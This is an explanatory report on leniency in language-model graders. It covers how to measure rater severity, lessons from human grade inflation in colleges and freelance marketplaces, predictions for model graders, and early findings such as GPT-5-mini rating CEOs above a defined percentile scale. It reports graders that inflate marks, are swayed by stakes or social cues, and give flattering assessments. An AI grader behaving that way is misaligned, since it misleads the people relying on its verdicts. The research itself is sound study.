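# Leniency in AI graders and what research on human grade inflation predicts

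## What do leniency, grade inflation and drift mean, and how are they measured?

A model grader is a language model that gives a piece of work a score or a verdict, usually using a rubric the user supplies. Papers also call it an LLM judge, an autograder or an automated evaluator. Researchers have studied human graders for about a century and have found that teachers, managers and peer reviewers mark generously under fairly predictable conditions, such as when the grade has consequences or when they know the author. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then tune them partly on people's approval, so the models may have picked up the same habits.

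Model graders have three main uses. Researchers use them to score benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI systems. In *Context Over Content*, for example, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label 1,520 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Developers also use graders in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model's well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. The grader's score is the reward, so the trained model drifts towards whatever the grader scores highly. Finally, model graders mark human work. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tests them on Estonian exam essays, and *Prestige over merit* (2025) has a model review scientific manuscripts and rate them from 1 to 100.

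### Four patterns that look alike

A rater is a person or model that gives scores. A rater is lenient if it tends to score above a stated reference for the same work, and severe if it tends to score below it. These are tendencies across many pieces of work, so one generous mark is only weak evidence of leniency.

High marks can come from a constant offset, a social cue or a change over time. People often confuse all three with compression, which is the crowding of scores into a narrow part of the scale. A social cue is information about the author, the author's relationship with the grader or the consequences of the mark, none of which changes the quality of the work. The invented scores below are for five essays marked from 0 to 10.

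| Pattern | Condition | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted reference | | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Constant offset | always | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Compression | always | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Social cue | no note about the author | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Social cue | note: "she may lose her scholarship" | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Change over time | January | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
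| Change over time | June | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

Three rows are identical, so one set of marks with a mean of 6 can't show whether the grader is always generous, was influenced by the scholarship note, or has become more lenient since January. Distinguishing these requires a second set of marks: trusted scores to measure the offset, marks for the same essays without the note to measure the effect of the cue, or marks given to the same essays at an earlier date to measure the change over time.

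Leniency drift is a shift towards leniency in the same rater, whether caused by time or an irrelevant cue. Grade inflation, a broader term, is a rise in average grades over time that better work does not explain. Grades can inflate without any rater drifting if lenient raters replace severe ones. With model graders, this can happen overnight when a provider releases a new version.

Compression is easy to mistake for leniency because a compressing grader scores weak work too high. In the table, it gives essay A two points too many and essay E two too few, so the mean doesn't change. If the scores crowd near the top of the scale, the mean also rises, which hides the compression. Zhang and Yang (2026) found a case of this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, where successive versions of the same models scored research proposals. One new version, Mistral-Small 3.2, was more lenient on average than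 its predecessor, but it gave 93% of the proposals the same score while still writing a different, specific rationale for each. Subtracting a constant would still leave those proposals tied. Better prompts may not help either. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), models scoring on a 0–5 clinical scale kept avoiding the ends of the scale even after the prompt included scored examples.

Errors in human marks can make a model appear to compress scores more than it does. Suppose a researcher sorts essays by a human mark and finds that the model scores the bottom fifth too high and the top fifth too low. The bottom fifth includes essays that the human happened to underrate, and any second rater would score those higher. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, avoided this problem by sorting English essays on one trained rater's marks and comparing the models with a second rater, whose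 errors are independent of the sorting. Two of the four essay sets still showed compression, one showed none and one showed the reverse.

### The many-facet Rasch model

An average mark mixes the rater's generosity with the quality of the work and the difficulty of the task. The standard tool for pulling these apart is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to models that label social media comments, and Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, to models that grade news summaries. It concerns the choice between two neighbouring scores:

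$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds of score k rather than k−1. On the right, θ is the quality of the work, α is the severity of the rater, and δ is the difficulty of the task or criterion. The step threshold, τ<sub>k</sub>, is the extra difficulty of getting from score k−1 to score k. All four are measured in logits, the units of natural log-odds.

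A pass/fail decision, for example, has one threshold. If the four terms sum to zero, the odds of a pass are e<sup>0</sup> = 1, so the chance of a pass is 50%. If a rater one logit more lenient grades the same work, the sum becomes 1, the odds become e<sup>1</sup> ≈ 2.72, and the chance of a pass rises to 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. A rater one logit more severe than the original would pass the same work about 27% of the time.

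The same logit of leniency matters less for work far from the pass mark. An essay with a 95% chance of passing has odds of 19 to 1. One logit multiplies those odds by 2.72, which raises the chance only to 98%. So a test set of clearly good and clearly bad work can make a lenient grader look harmless.

When a scale has more than two grades, leniency adds up over the steps between them. Suppose the grades are fail, pass and distinction, with thresholds at −1 and +1 logits, and the other terms cancel. An essay then has a 21% chance of a fail, 58% of a pass and 21% of a distinction. One logit of leniency changes these chances to 6%, 47% and 47%, which more than doubles the chance of a distinction for the same essay.

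Estimating severity requires raters whose work overlaps, and ideally every rater grades every item. The data then determine how raters differ in severity, but the analyst must set the zero point. Sachdeva and Boudol set it by fixing the comment scores and question difficulties at values estimated from human annotators, which lets them compare each model's severity with the range among humans. Their results are easy to misread because they call a rater "severe" if it is less likely to label a comment hateful. In general, a severe rater seldom gives the high category, whatever that category means.

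The basic model makes the strong assumptions that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity is constant, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Of the four patterns, only a constant offset fits these assumptions. Compression requires another parameter for how sharply a rater separates good work from bad. A social effect means that severity depends on whose work it is, and Mignemi and colleagues add a term for each pairing of rater and subject that can account for such a bias. Their model also lets a mark depend on the quality of the work rated just before.

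A simpler way to detect a shift in severity is to estimate it twice. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models rate the same comments with the questions in normal and in reversed order. The order is irrelevant to what the comments contain, but severity changed significantly in four models. For GPT-OSS 120B, reversing the order divided the odds of moving up a category by 1.84, a shift of about 0.6 logits. An experimenter can report the effect of a social cue in the same units.

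### Why correlation cannot reveal leniency

Researchers mostly validate model graders by correlating their scores with human scores, as Cong and colleagues note. Correlation cannot detect leniency, because the formula subtracts each rater's mean from that rater's scores. Adding one point to every mark also raises the mean by one point, so the correlation stays the same. This is why the constant offset in the invented table correlates perfectly with the trusted reference. The compressed row does too, because the formula also divides by each rater's spread.

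Graders whose marks correlate similarly with human marks can still differ widely in leniency. Sunkavalli had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam. Their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Rank correlations and leaderboard positions do not reveal such differences either. Quadratically weighted kappa, a common agreement statistic that penalises large disagreements more, falls when a grader marks consistently too high or too low, but it does not show which. The signed average difference between the grader's marks and the reference marks shows the direction, and reporting it requires no extra data.

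Correlation is still useful when the only question is which of two essays is better, because a constant offset cancels out. The offset matters when the score itself decides something, such as who passes.

### Yes/no grading

Many model graders return only pass or fail. Two rates describe such a grader. The true-pass rate (sensitivity) is the share of good work that it passes, and the false-pass rate (one minus specificity) is the share of bad work that it passes. Researchers can estimate both, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does, by running the grader on a small set of work with trusted labels and counting how much of the good work and how much of the bad work it passes.

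Both rates are necessary because a grader that passes everything has a perfect true-pass rate but also a false-pass rate of 100%. Leniency raises both rates, though not equally. Suppose good work lies two logits above the pass line and bad work two logits below. A neutral grader passes 88% of the good work and 12% of the bad. A grader one logit more lenient passes 95% of the good work and 27% of the bad, which raises the true-pass rate by 7 points and the false-pass rate by 15.

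The raw pass rate mixes these rates with the quality of the pool. If g is the share of work that is truly good, then, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out in slightly different symbols,

observed pass rate = g × true-pass rate + (1 − g) × false-pass rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a grader that passes 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. If only 20% of the work is good, this grader passes 42%. If 90% is good, it passes 84%. The two errors cancel when 75% of the work is good. Below that point the pass rate is higher than the share of good work, and above it the pass rate is lower. The same grader can therefore look lenient on a weak pool of work and severe on a strong one without changing.

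The meaning of a published percentage also depends on its denominator. Sunkavalli reports false passes as a percentage of all essays. If some essays are good, this figure is lower than the percentage of bad essays that were passed.

### What counts as evidence of a social effect

If a model gives higher marks to students with sympathetic stories, those students may have written better essays. To rule this out, experimenters have the grader mark each essay twice, with and without the story, and compare the two marks. Gupta and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with their 1,520 responses. They fixed the texts before grading began, then changed one sentence in the instructions, about what low or high scores would mean for the model under evaluation. They measured the average change in verdict per response, so differences in quality between responses don't affect the result.

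However, the version with the cue is also one sentence longer, and a longer or oddly worded prompt might change the scores regardless of its content. A third version, with a neutral sentence of the same length and style in the same place, would control for this. Gupta and colleagues had no such version. Verdicts mostly became more lenient under all three of their sentences, including one they had expected to make graders stricter. That could be a general response to mentions of consequences, or at least partly a response to an extra sentence. A neutral sentence would have helped separate these explanations.

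Evidence on how much neutral text affects scores is mixed. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that padding answers with a restatement of the scenario made them 77% longer but left an automated system's scores practically unchanged. Zhang and Yang gave old and new graders packets of facts to see whether shared information would bring their scores closer together. Packets of irrelevant facts narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, and relevant facts did no better. Without the irrelevant packets, they would have attributed the effect to the content of the facts rather than the format. Experiments need a neutral-text control because nobody can know in advance whether such text will affect a particular grader.

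Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, show why the control is useful. They told model graders that someone had already screened the work and found it faulty. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of equal length, while notes that asserted a fault had a much larger effect, so the difference came from the assertion. These notes made a claim about the verdict rather than the author, but the same logic applies to claims about the author.

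The other rival explanation is chance, because model graders often answer differently when they see an identical prompt again. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to wording, therefore sends one prompt twice and counts only the instability that rewording adds beyond that. Brown and colleagues ran each version three times and took the majority verdict, which reduces the noise but does not remove it. Their main measure is the share of initially correct verdicts that the note overturned. Noise can only raise this share, because a correct verdict can only change to a wrong one. The measure therefore needs a baseline, which is the share of those verdicts that flip when the grader runs again without the note.

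Two refinements help when the cue concerns the author. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attaches labels to two competing responses in one fixed template, then swaps the labels so that neither response keeps the favourable one. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) gives each of 600 essays a male, a female and a neutral author. It examines written feedback, not grades, but the neutral version would be just as useful for grades, because without it a gap between men and women could mean either generosity to one group or harshness to the other.

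### More lenient than which humans?

Whether a model is "more lenient than humans" depends on which humans it is compared with. If a model gives a set of essays an average score of 6, while crowd workers average 7 and experts 5, the model is more severe than the crowd workers but more lenient than the experts.

Human panels sometimes differ this much, but the trained raters of Sunkavalli's English essays differed from each other in average severity by only about 1% of the scale. In the Estonian trial exam, two human graders marked 764 essays. One gave the top mark seven times and the other twice, never to the same essay. Cong and colleagues compared their larger model graders first with a mixed panel of three experts and five crowd workers, then with the experts alone. The rank correlation between model and human estimates of quality rose from 0.41 to 0.69, with the same models and summaries.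 This correlation measures ordering, but a change of panel that affects the ordering can also shift the human baseline against which leniency is measured.

Sunkavalli's human marks for the Brazilian essays came from essay-correction websites that publish one set of marks per essay and don't identify the marker. He therefore also measured each model against the average of the models instead of the human marks. The order of the twelve models and the 219-point spread between them stayed the same. Only claims that a model is stricter or more lenient than people depend on the websites' anonymous markers.

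Sometimes no human reference is necessary. Brown and colleagues took their correct answers from programs that test whether a task succeeded. A paired experiment compares a grader's marks with and without a cue, so it can show a social effect clearly even where experts disagree about what the work deserves. It measures the direction and size of the shift, but not whether the final mark is too high. For example, a severe grader that gives a higher mark when told about a scholarship may end up closer to what the essay deserves.

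## Why did grades rise in schools and universities, and what does that predict for model graders?

American colleges have one of the longest records of human raters becoming more generous. Researchers have proposed several causes, each of which requires certain conditions. For instance, teachers would mark generously to get better student reviews only if those reviews could affect their careers. A model grader meets some of these conditions but not others, so what to expect from it depends on which causes raised college grades.

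### Nearly a century of rising grades

Rojstaczer and Healy (2010), in *Grading in American Colleges and Universities*, collected recent grades from more than 160 institutions with over two million students, and historical data from more than 80. Since the 1960s, the average grade has risen by about 0.1 per decade on the American four-point scale (A = 4, B = 3, C = 2). Grades rose measurably in the 1930s and 1940s, rose sharply in the 1960s, stayed level or fell for about a decade, and began to rise again in the 1980s. By the time of the study, the average was 3.3 at private institutions and 3.0 at public ones.

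The University of Washington's *Grade Inflation* reproduces later figures from the same two researchers, covering more than 200 colleges. A's made up about 43% of all letter grades, 28 percentage points more than in 1960. The share of B's hardly changed, so the rise in A's was matched by a fall in grades below B.

Harvard's recent increase is much steeper. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the share of students in the university's philosophy courses who got A's rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% ten years later. That is an increase of 36 points in a decade, compared with 28 points nationally in about half a century. Across all of Harvard, the share of A's was 60.2% before it fell to 53.4% in the fall semester of 2025, according to the economics site econlife (2026). The faculty has since voted to cap the number of A's.

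### How much of the rise did students earn?

Rojstaczer and Healy doubt that better work explains the rise in grades, at least since the 1980s. Students' entrance test scores had not increased, surveys found students less engaged with their studies, and graduates' literacy had declined. These are national averages, though, and a selective college may well have attracted better students even though the average did not rise.

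*Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* (Bar and Zussman, 2005) estimates how much of the rise in grades at Cornell University could be due to better students. It multiplies the grade increase associated with each extra point on the SAT, the standard entrance test, by the improvement in SAT scores between 2000 and 2004. Over that period, the average score rose from 686 to 698 in mathematics and from 679 to 689 in the verbal test. Better students could account for a rise of just under 0.03 grade points, about a third of the actual rise of almost 0.08.

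The other two thirds are unexplained, but that doesn't show that teachers became more lenient. SAT scores measure only ability at entry, and students might also have worked harder or had better teaching. Bar and Zussman quote the Harvard professor Harvey Mansfield, who argued that a college with better students should raise its standards. On that view, even the explained third is inflation, because an A should mark distinction among one's classmates. If an A instead stands for a fixed level of work, better students should get more A's. Anyone who claims that a grader is lenient has to decide which of these the grade should mean.

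Since late 2022, students have also been able to hand in work written by a language model. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (Potasznik and Haehn, 2026) cites an Israeli study by Hausman and colleagues of courses in which AI could do the assignments. Average grades in those courses rose by one point out of 100 in 2022–23 and by one and a half in 2023–24, while failure rates fell by a third. This could have happened without teachers relaxing their standards or students learning more, if AI improved the submitted work.

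AI can explain little of the rise in grades at Harvard. The share of A's in philosophy rose by 36 points, but 28 of those came before the release of ChatGPT, bringing the share to 58% in 2021–22.

### Teachers whose students rate them

Many colleges ask students to evaluate their teachers and use the results in promotion decisions. If students give better evaluations to easy graders, teachers can improve their evaluations by giving higher marks. Rojstaczer and Healy consider this incentive a likely influence on the rise in grades since the 1980s.

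The best-known test took place at Duke University in 1998–99. *The DUET Experiment* (Johnson, 2003) describes a website where students answered 38 questions about each of their courses. The site collected 11,521 evaluations from 1,894 students, 29% of those eligible, and linked each evaluation to the student's transcript. The University of Michigan's *Grade inflation remedies needed, says book by U-M professor* reports Johnson's findings that professors who gave higher average grades were almost twice as likely to get higher evaluations, and that ratings jumped when a student's expected grade rose from a B to an A.

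This association could exist even if students don't reward leniency, because a good teacher may get both better work and better evaluations. Johnson therefore had first-year students evaluate their autumn courses twice, once about ten weeks into the semester and again the following spring, when they knew their final grades. The student and the course are the same both times, so a change in the evaluation is more likely to come from the grade. However, the last month of teaching also fell between the two surveys and could have affected the second evaluation.

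Wellesley College later moved in the opposite direction with a policy that held average grades to a standard of 3.3. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014) studied it in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*. Student evaluations of professors dropped in the departments that had previously graded above that standard, according to *Grade Inflation* (2014), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Because the college imposed the change, the drop cannot simply reflect a difference in skill between professors who choose to grade leniently and those who choose to grade strictly. However, students also became less likely to take courses in those departments, and those who still did may have been harder or easier to please.

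Students do seem to reward high grades, but the evidence that teachers inflate grades to get better evaluations is weaker. If they do, teachers without tenure should be the most lenient, since they can lose their jobs over a bad evaluation. In Cornell's economics department, Bar and Zussman found no significant difference between the average grades of tenured and untenured teachers, or between professors and other instructors. Across Cornell's College of Arts and Sciences, the share of tenured faculty also barely changed between 1990 and 2002, while grades rose. Data from one department can't rule out a modest effect, but the result is evidence against career anxiety as the main explanation. Grades also rose in the 1930s and 1940s, long before student evaluations became routine.

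A model grader may have been rewarded for leniency during training. Developers tune chat models on people's ratings of their answers, so if people prefer flattering assessments to honest ones, the tuning makes flattery more frequent. Nobody can reward the model for a kind mark at the time of grading, because it has no career and usually no memory of the people it has graded. The resemblance to student evaluations is closest when the author of the work is also the user who reads the verdict, and weaker when a researcher has a model score thousands of benchmark answers and no author is waiting for the result. Some developers also train graders to reproduce trusted marks, which penalises leniency.

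### Students who choose lenient courses

Average grades can rise even if every teacher's standards stay the same, because students can move to courses that are graded more leniently. Standards differ enough to make switching worthwhile. Johnson describes a mathematics class at Duke whose mean grade was a full letter below that of three other sections of the same course, although their students had nearly identical grade averages and SAT scores. On the Duke website, students could look up the average grades of courses they had not taken, and according to the University of Michigan, they were twice as likely to sign up for classes with an A-minus average as for those with a B average.

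Cornell accidentally tested this on a larger scale. In April 1996 its faculty senate voted to publish every course's median grade online and print it on transcripts. The senate hoped students would be more willing to take a hard course if transcript readers could see that a B-minus there was a good result. Cornell put the medians online, but *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) reports that they were still missing from transcripts more than a decade later. Students could now easily find the lenient courses, and their transcripts still showed an A without the course median.

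Bar and Zussman's earlier version of the study compared each course with itself over time, using more than 800,000 course enrolments between 1990 and 2004. Before the medians went online, a change in a course's median grade had no detectable effect on enrolment the next time the course ran. Afterwards, a median one full grade higher, such as an A instead of a B, was associated with 18% more students. Visits to the website peaked when students were choosing courses, at 103 a day during advance registration compared with 48 outside the registration periods.

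The strongest students responded least, presumably because they expected to do well anywhere. When the median was one grade higher, the share of students with top SAT scores fell by 4.5 percentage points, from an average of 35%.

The 18% figure calls for caution because it applies only to courses above the introductory level that ran once a year and had at least ten students. The effect became small and insignificant when Bar and Zussman added very small courses and courses that ran every semester. They had expected this, since the website did not list the very small courses and many of those that ran every semester are compulsory. A high median may also signal good teaching, in which case some students were looking for a better course rather than an easier one.

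Bar and Zussman call the result compositional grade inflation and illustrate it with two equally attractive courses. On a scale from 0 to 1, one course has a median grade of 0.875 and the other 0.625. If students don't know the medians, they split evenly between the courses and the overall average is 0.75. Once they know, 65% choose the lenient course and the average rises to 0.79. The effect was smaller when the researchers applied the 18% response to Cornell's actual courses, with the university-wide average rising from 3.25 to 3.27.

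The damage to rankings was larger. Bar and Zussman ranked each year's economics graduates twice, first by ordinary grade average and then after adjusting every grade for the average in its course. The two rankings differed more than three times as much among students who had access to the medians throughout their studies as among those who graduated before publication. A later theoretical paper by Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, *Putting grades in context*, shows that publishing grade distributions can raise average grades and make some transcripts less informative, although colleges do it for the opposite purpose.

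This mechanism can affect model graders even though they have no careers, because it only requires that people who benefit from high marks can choose who gives them. An AI developer who reports results on its own system can often choose the model grader, and the choice matters because models can differ widely in leniency when marking the same essays, as Sunkavalli found. Even a developer who doesn't intend to cheat may try three graders and keep the one whose verdicts seem most reasonable, which could easily be the one that scores its system highest. But a researcher who wants to tell good systems from bad ones has no use for a grader that passes everything, so selection should favour lenient graders mainly where the person choosing gains from high scores.

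### Departments and colleges that compete

Achen and Courant (2009), in *What Are Grades Made Of?*, describe grades as part of an economy inside the university. Deans expect departments to teach enough students, and a department short of students can attract more by grading generously. Teachers who give low grades also have to defend them to unhappy students. Achen and Courant therefore expect lower grades in courses that students have to take anyway and in courses with right and wrong answers, where a low mark is easy to justify.

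They tested this on grades from 25 departments at the University of Michigan between 1992 and 2008. Grades rose in almost all of them, by about 0.01 points a year, so a B would take about thirty years to become a B-plus. Grades differed much more between departments. In first- and second-year courses in 2005–07, the average was 2.87 in mathematics, 3.39 in English and 3.60 in comparative literature.

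These averages fit both explanations, because mathematics has large compulsory courses as well as checkable answers. Grades in geology and astronomy support the explanation that departments compete for students. Both subjects are quantitative, but their departments compete for students who merely need some science course, and their averages were 3.29 and 3.13, above the 3.00 in physics. First-year English composition better fits the explanation that teachers mark generously when a low mark is hard to defend. Nearly every student has to take it, so the department has no need to attract them, yet the average was a B-plus, no lower than in other English courses. Achen and Courant call this an anomaly for the argument about compulsory courses.

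Although this argument rests on only a few departments, the composition course is relevant to model graders. A model doesn't need to attract students, but it will often have to judge essays and chatbot answers by criteria as loose as those for good prose.

Competition between colleges may have had a larger effect. Rojstaczer and Healy found that private and public institutions graded similarly until the 1950s, when graduate and professional schools began to rely on numerical measures in admissions. Private colleges then raised their grades more than public ones, and they now grade students of the same measured ability 0.1 to 0.2 points higher. A former Dartmouth teacher recalled that the college inflated grades "so that our graduates would have more A's to wave around". Rojstaczer and Healy acknowledge that nobody fully understands why private and public grades diverged, and their evidence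 is mostly the timing. If they are right, grades rose when they began to affect decisions made outside the college.

The same situation arose with higher stakes during the Vietnam War. Bar and Zussman report a general agreement that grade inflation in the 1960s began with teachers who were reluctant to give male students low grades, because a student who failed might lose his protection from the draft. These teachers were trying to spare their students and gained nothing for themselves.

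When some teachers grade more leniently, the norm changes for the others. *Information and Inflation* uses Occidental College to show how this can happen. The college began telling its teachers the average grades across campus each semester. Courses that had graded below average then raised their grades by 0.08 points more than courses that had graded above it. Chance would produce some convergence, since a course with an unusually harsh year tends to move back towards its normal level. But no convergence appeared in the sciences, where chance should have had the same effect.

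Model graders do not see other graders' marks unless someone puts them in the prompt. But they may have learned a grading norm from the marked essays, reviews and recommendation letters in their training text, including any inflation in the human marks. The institutions around the models also have their own interests. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) argues that analysts usually suspect only the person being graded of gaming a test, when the evaluator may be gaming it too. A university that inflates grades may get happier students and larger donations from alumni, while the public loses a reliable signal. A company that sells automated essay marking to schools, or scores its own chatbot with a grader it picked, has a similar incentive.

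### Ratings in online markets

Online marketplaces sometimes record both a rater's public score and a more candid opinion, which college records rarely do, so researchers can measure inflation directly. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large website where employers hire freelancers for remote work and rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect score rose from a third at the beginning of the data to 85% at the end. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals.

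To test whether the freelancers had simply improved, the researchers trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the employer's written comment, then applied it to later comments. If employers had kept the same standards, the actual and predicted ratings should have risen together. Between 2006 and 2016, the actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the average predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. The comments didn't account for 0.61 of the 0.90-star rise, so about 68% of it was inflation.

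A simpler check also suggests that standards fell. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Written praise can inflate too, and if it did, the 68% estimate is too low. The estimate also depends on the method. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the study, attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. The abstract of the published article, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), says only that much of the rise was inflation.

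The website also asked employers for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor other employers would see. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the person again, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Among those who would definitely not rehire, 28% still gave at least four stars publicly. Employers almost never gave a good private rating and a bad public one. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly.

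In March 2015, the website announced that it would start showing each freelancer's average private rating to future employers. It updated the average only after every five new ratings, so a freelancer usually could not tell who had given a bad one, and employers who feared only retaliation could have stayed candid. But the private ratings began to rise, while the written comments did not become correspondingly warmer. The gap between the two grew by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, and by about as much when the researchers compared each employer's ratings with that employer's earlier ones.

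Averaged over the whole period after the announcement, that increase is small, about 8% of a standard deviation. But the gap widened by only about 0.07 points at first and kept growing in the following months. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers did not want to harm the freelancer's prospects. They also mention that freelancers may have pressured employers by telling them how much the private rating now mattered.

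Their theoretical model covers both. After a bad job, an employer either gives an honest bad rating or a dishonest good one. Honesty is worth b to the employer. A bad rating lowers the freelancer's future pay by Δw, and the employer bears a share c of that loss, through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. The employer gives a dishonest good rating when

$$b \le c\,\Delta w.$$

Publishing the private ratings increased Δw, since a freelancer could now lose work over a bad rating. Anonymity was meant to keep c close to zero, but while it can prevent complaints, it doesn't stop raters from feeling guilty.

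In the model, Δw depends on how honest the other employers are. Suppose half of all freelancers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%. If every employer rates honestly, a future employer can expect a success rate of 68% from someone with a good rating and 32% from someone with a bad one, a difference of 36 points. If almost nobody gives bad ratings, a good rating is uninformative, and the expected success rate of someone who has one falls to the average of 50%. A bad rating still implies 32%, so the difference shrinks to 18 points. In this version of the model, inflation therefore reduces the harm of a bad rating, and ratings settle at some level instead of rising forever.

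Filippas and colleagues also describe a spiral in which a middling score becomes more harmful as the average rises, so raters start to avoid it too. This requires a scale with more than two grades, where the meaning of a middling score can change. Two stars out of five might at first mean a mediocre job and later a disastrous one.

The theory also predicts weak inflation in ratings of films and products, because raters have little reason to be lenient. Filippas and colleagues note that ratings on such sites are lower and more spread out, and in some cases fall over time. For model graders, this suggests that presenting the work as a particular person's should raise the mark more than presenting it as an anonymous text.

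Telling a model grader about the stakes could make it more lenient, because models learn from text by people who often wrote kinder verdicts when they knew a bad one would hurt someone. A model could reproduce that pattern without having their reasons. It loses nothing when a freelancer loses a contract, and no freelancer will refuse to work with it again. If c stood only for consequences to the rater, it would therefore be zero for a model, and telling the model about the stakes should change nothing. Training could also pass on an inflated scale, since a model that learned from reviews like those of 2015 would associate "terrible" with a higher score than one that learned from reviews like those of 2008.

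### Seven predictions

If model graders have picked up human habits, the following seven predictions should hold. The first five are about the marks, and the last two are about consequences and remedies.

1. Marks crowd near the top when standards are vague. Michigan's composition teachers graded generously without any need to attract students, and a model asked to rate "overall quality" from 1 to 10 has an even looser standard. The crowding should appear before anyone adds a social cue, and it should shrink when the same grader marks the same work against specific, checkable criteria.

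2. Stakes raise grades. A grader should give the same work a higher mark when the prompt mentions that a low one will cost the author a scholarship or a job. Pass/fail decisions should change most for work close to the pass mark, which is also where teachers are most tempted to round up. Because a model has nothing to fear from the author, a clear effect would point to learned habits. If there is no effect, that would suggest that human raters' leniency depends on motives that models lack.

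3. Status raises grades. College records offer little evidence on this, because grades at selective colleges are higher partly for the good reason that their students are stronger. The prediction rests on a more general argument: a rater who finds quality hard to judge has a reason to rely on the author's reputation. A famous name or university should therefore raise the mark for identical work, and do so more for a philosophy essay than for a calculation.

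4. Rapport and pressure raise grades. Low marks cost teachers arguments with students, and Achen and Courant suggest that teachers also favour the students who major in their subject. In 20 of Michigan's 25 departments grades were higher in advanced courses, though the students there were probably better as well. A model should become more generous when the author chats with it, flatters it or disputes the first mark. The effect should be larger when the author is the user than when a third party submits the work.

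5. Grades rise over time. A model that nobody alters cannot come under the influence of new colleagues or a new dean, so its marks for the same work should stay level from one month to the next. Increases should instead come from new versions, from users who switch to more generous graders, and from long sessions in which earlier marks stay in view. Regrading an anchor set, a fixed collection of works with trusted scores, would show whether the grader has changed or the work has improved.

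6. Inflated grades inform less and weaken effort. At Cornell the standard deviation of grades fell from 0.83 to 0.77 between 1990 and 2004 as marks moved towards the top of the scale. Lenient model graders should likewise separate good systems from bad ones less well. A model in training should also improve less if it already gets full reward for mediocre answers, much as a student who is sure of an A has less reason to study.

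7. Blinding, comparison and caps help, at a price. Hiding the author's name should remove the effect of status, but it also removes information that is sometimes relevant. Comparing essays in pairs shows which is better but not whether either deserves to pass. A cap on top marks forces a grader to use more of the scale and will treat an unusually strong group unfairly. Cornell's experience suggests testing even harmless-looking remedies before relying on them, since the published medians led students to the lenient courses.

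## Are model graders generous before any social cue is added?

Whether model graders are generous depends on the task. They rate executives and job applications generously, and many do the same with scientific papers. They also pass a large share of the wrong answers they check. But on school essays and programming exercises, most give lower marks than human graders do. None of the prompts behind these results contains a sad story, a plea or a warning about consequences, so the results show how models grade before anyone tries to influence them.

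### Performance ratings

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, collected published rating distributions from firms that use five-point scales, including a survey of 63 of the Fortune 100 companies. Managers very rarely gave the two lowest ratings, and they rated many more employees above the middle of the scale than below it. The most common rating was the middle one or the one above it.

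The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to rate the performance of every S&P 500 chief executive in 2024. The prompt gave the executive's name, the company and a scale from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding"). It contained no facts about performance, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. About 60% of the executives got a 3, almost nobody got a 1 or a 2, and the average was 3.41.

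These ratings alone don't prove leniency, because any number of executives could deserve to be called outstanding. A second prompt therefore defined the five scores as fifths of the S&P 500, with 1 as the bottom fifth, so 20% of executives should get each score. GPT-5-mini gave a 1 to 0.2% of them, or one person out of about 500, and a 2 to 3.4%. The average score rose to 3.57, but it would have been 3 if the model had followed the definition.

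Ignorance does not explain the high ratings well. A rater who knows nothing about an executive has good reason to answer 3, because that guess can never be far wrong. Ratings would then cluster around the middle rather than skew high.

People usually spread their ratings out more when they compare several employees at once, so Rilke and Sliwka also had the model rate executives in random groups of three or five. The ratings spread out, but mostly upwards. In groups of five, the average rose by another 0.21 points on the worded scale and 0.11 on the percentile scale. The model still put only 0.8% of executives in the bottom fifth.

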